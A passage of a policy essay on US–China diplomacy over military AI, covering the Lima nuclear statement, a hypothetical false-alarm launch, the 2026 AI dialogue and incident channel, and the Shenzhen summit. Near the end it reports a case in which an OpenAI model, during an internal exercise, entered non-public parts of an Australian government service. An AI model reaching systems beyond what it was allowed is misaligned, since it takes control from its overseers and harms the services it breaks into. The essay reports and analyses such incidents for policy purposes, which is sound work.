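- direction of forces, which at its extreme means automated launch

The Lima statement clearly applies only to that extreme case. If AI detected an apparent attack, estimated its size, selected targets and recommended a response, a president who then gave the order would still have made "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Yet the participants thought that using AI to support decisions could carry extreme risks, and that using it to combine data from early-warning sensors might make an accidental error more likely.

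The statement could be read more broadly to cover early warning and targeting advice, since leaders whose only information comes from a machine are doubtfully in control of the decision in any useful sense. The Western formula directly supports this reading, because early warning and targeting advice "inform" a decision. But China did not accept that formula in Seoul, and the word "informing" does not appear in the Lima text. An American official who claimed that the statement covers early warning would be relying on an interpretation that Beijing has never endorsed.

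### A launch on a false warning

Suppose a nuclear-armed state uses AI to combine data from satellites and radars. The software detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once in 27 years. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, then over a million days the software would almost certainly detect the one real attack and would also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

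One night the software mistakes an unusual pattern of reflected sunlight for forty missiles. It reports an attack with "99 percent confidence" and estimates that the first warhead will land in twelve minutes. Officers need four minutes to reach the president. A second AI system then displays three options, all of them retaliatory strikes. The president asks whether the radars confirm the attack, and an officer says yes, because the screen shows a single combined assessment. The president approves a launch without knowing that the radars have detected nothing and that the software has discounted their data.

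Both governments could maintain that the launch complied with the Lima statement because a human made the decision. The errors came before that decision, when the software misread the satellite data, the display hid the disagreement between the sensors, and the president took "99 percent" as the probability of an attack. The Western formula would do somewhat better, since it requires human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision. An analyst who examined the radar data separately might have noticed the contradiction. But the formula would also allow an analyst to merely approve the software's assessment, which would have changed nothing.

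*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the two problems on which the example depends. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. The other is lack of time, since faster systems leave leaders fewer minutes to question them. A panelist at the Washington meeting made the related point that slow human communication can help calm a crisis. Better safeguards, none of which the Lima statement requires, would therefore include separate displays for each sensor, an option to wait, and a rule that no system can confirm its own warning.

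### First of its kind, or free of cost?

The main argument for the statement is that it was new. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before, and an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, identified the nuclear sentence as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated what was said at Woodside. Sullivan argued in Lima that the two countries had to "start somewhere" and that the agreement laid a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety.

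Critics can reply that neither government had to change anything. The United States had made a broader promise two years earlier. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, so China gave up no known plan. He later conceded that the statement might look like "low-hanging fruit", but answered that there is no such thing in negotiations with the Chinese government on serious security matters.

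Sullivan has an interest in making his own agreement look valuable, but independent evidence supports what he says about Russia. The Arms Control Association notes that in December 2024 Moscow opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. So Xi took a small diplomatic risk by accepting even a short sentence on the subject. That risk has since diminished, because Russia declared in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs.

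China's later statements give the critics further evidence. Its submission to the UN on military AI, five months after Lima, mentions neither the Lima meeting nor nuclear weapons, though it was an obvious place to repeat the pledge. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" but did not refer specifically to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the Trump administration restated the broader American policy of keeping a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

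The statement was a diplomatic achievement, since American officials had sought it for more than a year and failed to get it at Woodside. But there is no sign that it has changed how either country runs its nuclear forces. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Kimball, who directs the association, calls the principle "necessary" but "insufficient". He proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers, regular reports on the AI tools they use, and technical "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also urged Trump and Xi to open talks on this at their Washington summit in September 2026.

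## The AI dialogue agreed by Trump and Xi in 2026

Official talks on AI did not resume when Trump returned to office in January 2025. In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the Chinese government published an action plan on global AI governance. Both extended China's 2023 initiative and were directed at countries in general rather than at the United States.

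Trump and Xi held their first summit of 2026 in Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists results on subjects from Boeing aircraft and beef to Iran and North Korea but has no item on AI, though the presidents may have discussed it. They created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. The economic officials who prepared that visit, rather than the diplomats who had met in Geneva, restarted the talks on AI.

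### A restart within the trade talks

American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York for their eighth round of consultations on 19–20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first only under that mechanism. The spokesperson announced agreement on several trade matters but gave no result for AI.

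US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked over the weekend on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US officials announced the plan before the presidents met, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

One obstacle in Geneva was that Chinese officials wanted to discuss export controls, which the American delegates had no authority to negotiate. Moving AI into the trade talks removed this obstacle because trade negotiators can discuss both AI and export controls. But either government could now withhold cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on tariffs or chips, although nobody has reported this happening.

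### Two names for one forum

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results late on Friday night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026), and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

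| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

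The two passages are nearly identical apart from the names. This is an improvement on Woodside, where Washington described talks about risk and Beijing described cooperation. The phrase "risks and benefits" covers both. Xi had used it with Trump on 24 September, when he also proposed that the two countries jointly guard against "misuse or malicious use of AI". Both governments refer to a "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York session as the first.

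Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses human abilities, but American officials do not use the term in that sense. The White House said the two sides had agreed to adopt the new name, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports, but the Chinese text does not support this. In China's later account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence".

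The difference could affect which accidents are reported. An official reluctant to report an accident caused by an ordinary AI system could argue that it was not an "SI incident". A shared definition would rule out that argument, but neither passage contains one.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts told the network that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

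### What Bessent expected the dialogue to cover

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

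This American agenda was longer than the one in the September texts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these areas of work. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Even that could be difficult with model testing, because a detailed test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, for example, shows which attacks the test's designers worry about.

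Bessent had little room to offer more. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He also dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media accused an American AI executive of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Each side suspected that restrictions would favour the other, so it was easier to agree to exchange views and report accidents than to limit what either country could build.

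### The incident channel

Under the plan, either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own AI models. This could help prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report published a week before the summit, describes what could happen if AI disrupted nuclear command systems or started a military cyberattack. Leaders on the other side might have only minutes to decide how to respond. They might be persuaded to wait if they were told that the system had acted without orders.

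The idea comes from Cold War practice. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. In 1987 they agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres, which stay open 24 hours a day. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses these centres as a model for the AI channel.

Specialists had been proposing a US–China version for some time. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, carried a proposal, apparently from 2024, for an "AI hotline" covering civilian and military systems. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by logogram before the September agreement, favoured a narrower, voluntary arrangement that would carry only technical information about incidents and impose no enforceable commitments. Officials would use it regularly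 for routine messages so that it would work in an emergency.

The September texts leave open who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident and what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche made a similar criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still misread a technical event as an attack.

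The Treasury and China's commerce ministry have been the most visible participants in the talks, but neither is an obvious place to receive an overnight warning about a runaway cyber operation. A permanent duty office, like the nuclear centres, would suit the task better. It would also need technical staff and quick access to military commanders. Even a well-staffed hotline works only if both governments are willing to keep it open. China shut several military channels in 2022, when relations were poor and the two sides most needed them.

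A case reported by CNN in September shows how hard it would be to define an incident. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot that spring to combine public information with secret intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship in the Middle East, and aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake.

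An AI error had brought American forces close to a confrontation with a Chinese vessel, which is a good reason to call this an AI incident. American officials could plausibly have classed it as an intelligence failure and kept quiet, since the chatbot had not escaped anyone's control, the boarding never took place, and reporting the episode would have revealed to Beijing a secret operation and the intelligence behind it. But if the boarding had gone ahead, a message explaining the error might have helped to prevent retaliation.

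EconoTimes describes a case that presents the opposite problem. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. This fits Bessent's description of an incident involving a country's models better than the ship case does, but it created no obvious danger of a clash between the US and China. A definition based on loss of control would include the Australian case but not the ship case, while one based on the risk of a crisis would include only the ship case. The governments could cover both, but only by accepting more reports and more disclosure.

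If Beijing reported that an experimental Chinese model had accidentally broken into an American power company's network, Washington would want to know how to stop the model and whether the report was true, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Chinese officials might refuse to share technical details that would expose their methods. Some rules agreed beforehand would help, such as a minimum set of facts for every alert and a named official to answer questions, but they would not remove the problem of trust.

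On 18 November, Al-Sayed still described the channel as something the presidents might discuss establishing. The September announcement was therefore an agreement to build the channel, and there is no public evidence that it is in use yet.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Their governments have given different impressions of what they decided about AI.

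The American account comes from a CNBC interview the next day, in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" made by SI and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". He then said, more narrowly, that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, covers the interview and says he also referred to other safeguards, without naming any.

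Neither of two Chinese accounts confirms Bessent's claim. In the readout by the state news agency Xinhua, which Guangming Online carried as *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions or any agreement on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry also describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

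China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong. Its formal readout in Lima also left out the sentence on military AI, but the foreign ministry included it in a commentary published the same morning. Chinese officials have called for human control of weapons since 2021, so Xi would have conceded little by agreeing to the principle. But Bessent was paraphrasing a private conversation, and Xi may have made a general remark about human control that the Americans took as a military commitment.

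If both governments did accept Bessent's version, it would cover conventional attacks and perhaps cyber operations, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But its wording would be weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision by watching a screen or approving a list of targets, whereas Lima requires "human control". Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and Bessent moved between "any military decisions" and major ones. Until the two governments publish a common text, the understanding has less standing than the sentence agreed in Lima.

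It is also unclear whether the November exchange promised in Washington took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

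As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expected them to focus on the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce.

### The initiative's part in the 2026 talks

As far as is known, the idea for the incident channel came from American officials and unofficial experts, not from the initiative. Bessent worked on it before the summit, and proposals for such a channel had circulated for some time. The initiative has no scheme for governments to report incidents to each other. The closest it comes is a general call for countries to exchange information on AI governance, which is too broad to have supplied the idea. The origin of the dialogue itself is less certain because neither government has said who proposed putting AI on the agenda in New York.

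Xi's words in Shenzhen match the initiative more closely. The initiative calls for AI that "always remains under human control", the exact phrase in Xinhua's English readout. China's 2022 paper on AI ethics uses slightly different wording in English, but that may be only a matter of translation, and by 2026 a speechwriter could have found the phrase in many places. The initiative also asked the organisations that build AI to keep it under control, while Xi asked the Chinese and American governments to coordinate in doing so.

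Bessent's talk of keeping human judgment in command is close to Xi's phrase, but American policy already required human involvement in nuclear decisions, and Bessent had his own reasons for saying it. The similarity would be more significant if an agreed text had included Xi's phrase. In September the two governments agreed on "risks and benefits", and neither AI passage mentions human control or cites the initiative.

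Beijing has also kept its programme for global governance separate from the dialogue. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, whether talks between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that China supports the UN as "the main channel" and is willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His answer repeats China's position in Geneva and fits the initiative's preference for discussions at the UN. Chinese diplomats pursue most of the initiative outside the dialogue, which helps to explain why so little of it appears in the September agreement.

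Washington conceded nothing on the initiative's main demands. EconoTimes reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Three days before he met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The initiative had objected to measures of this kind three years earlier. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence.
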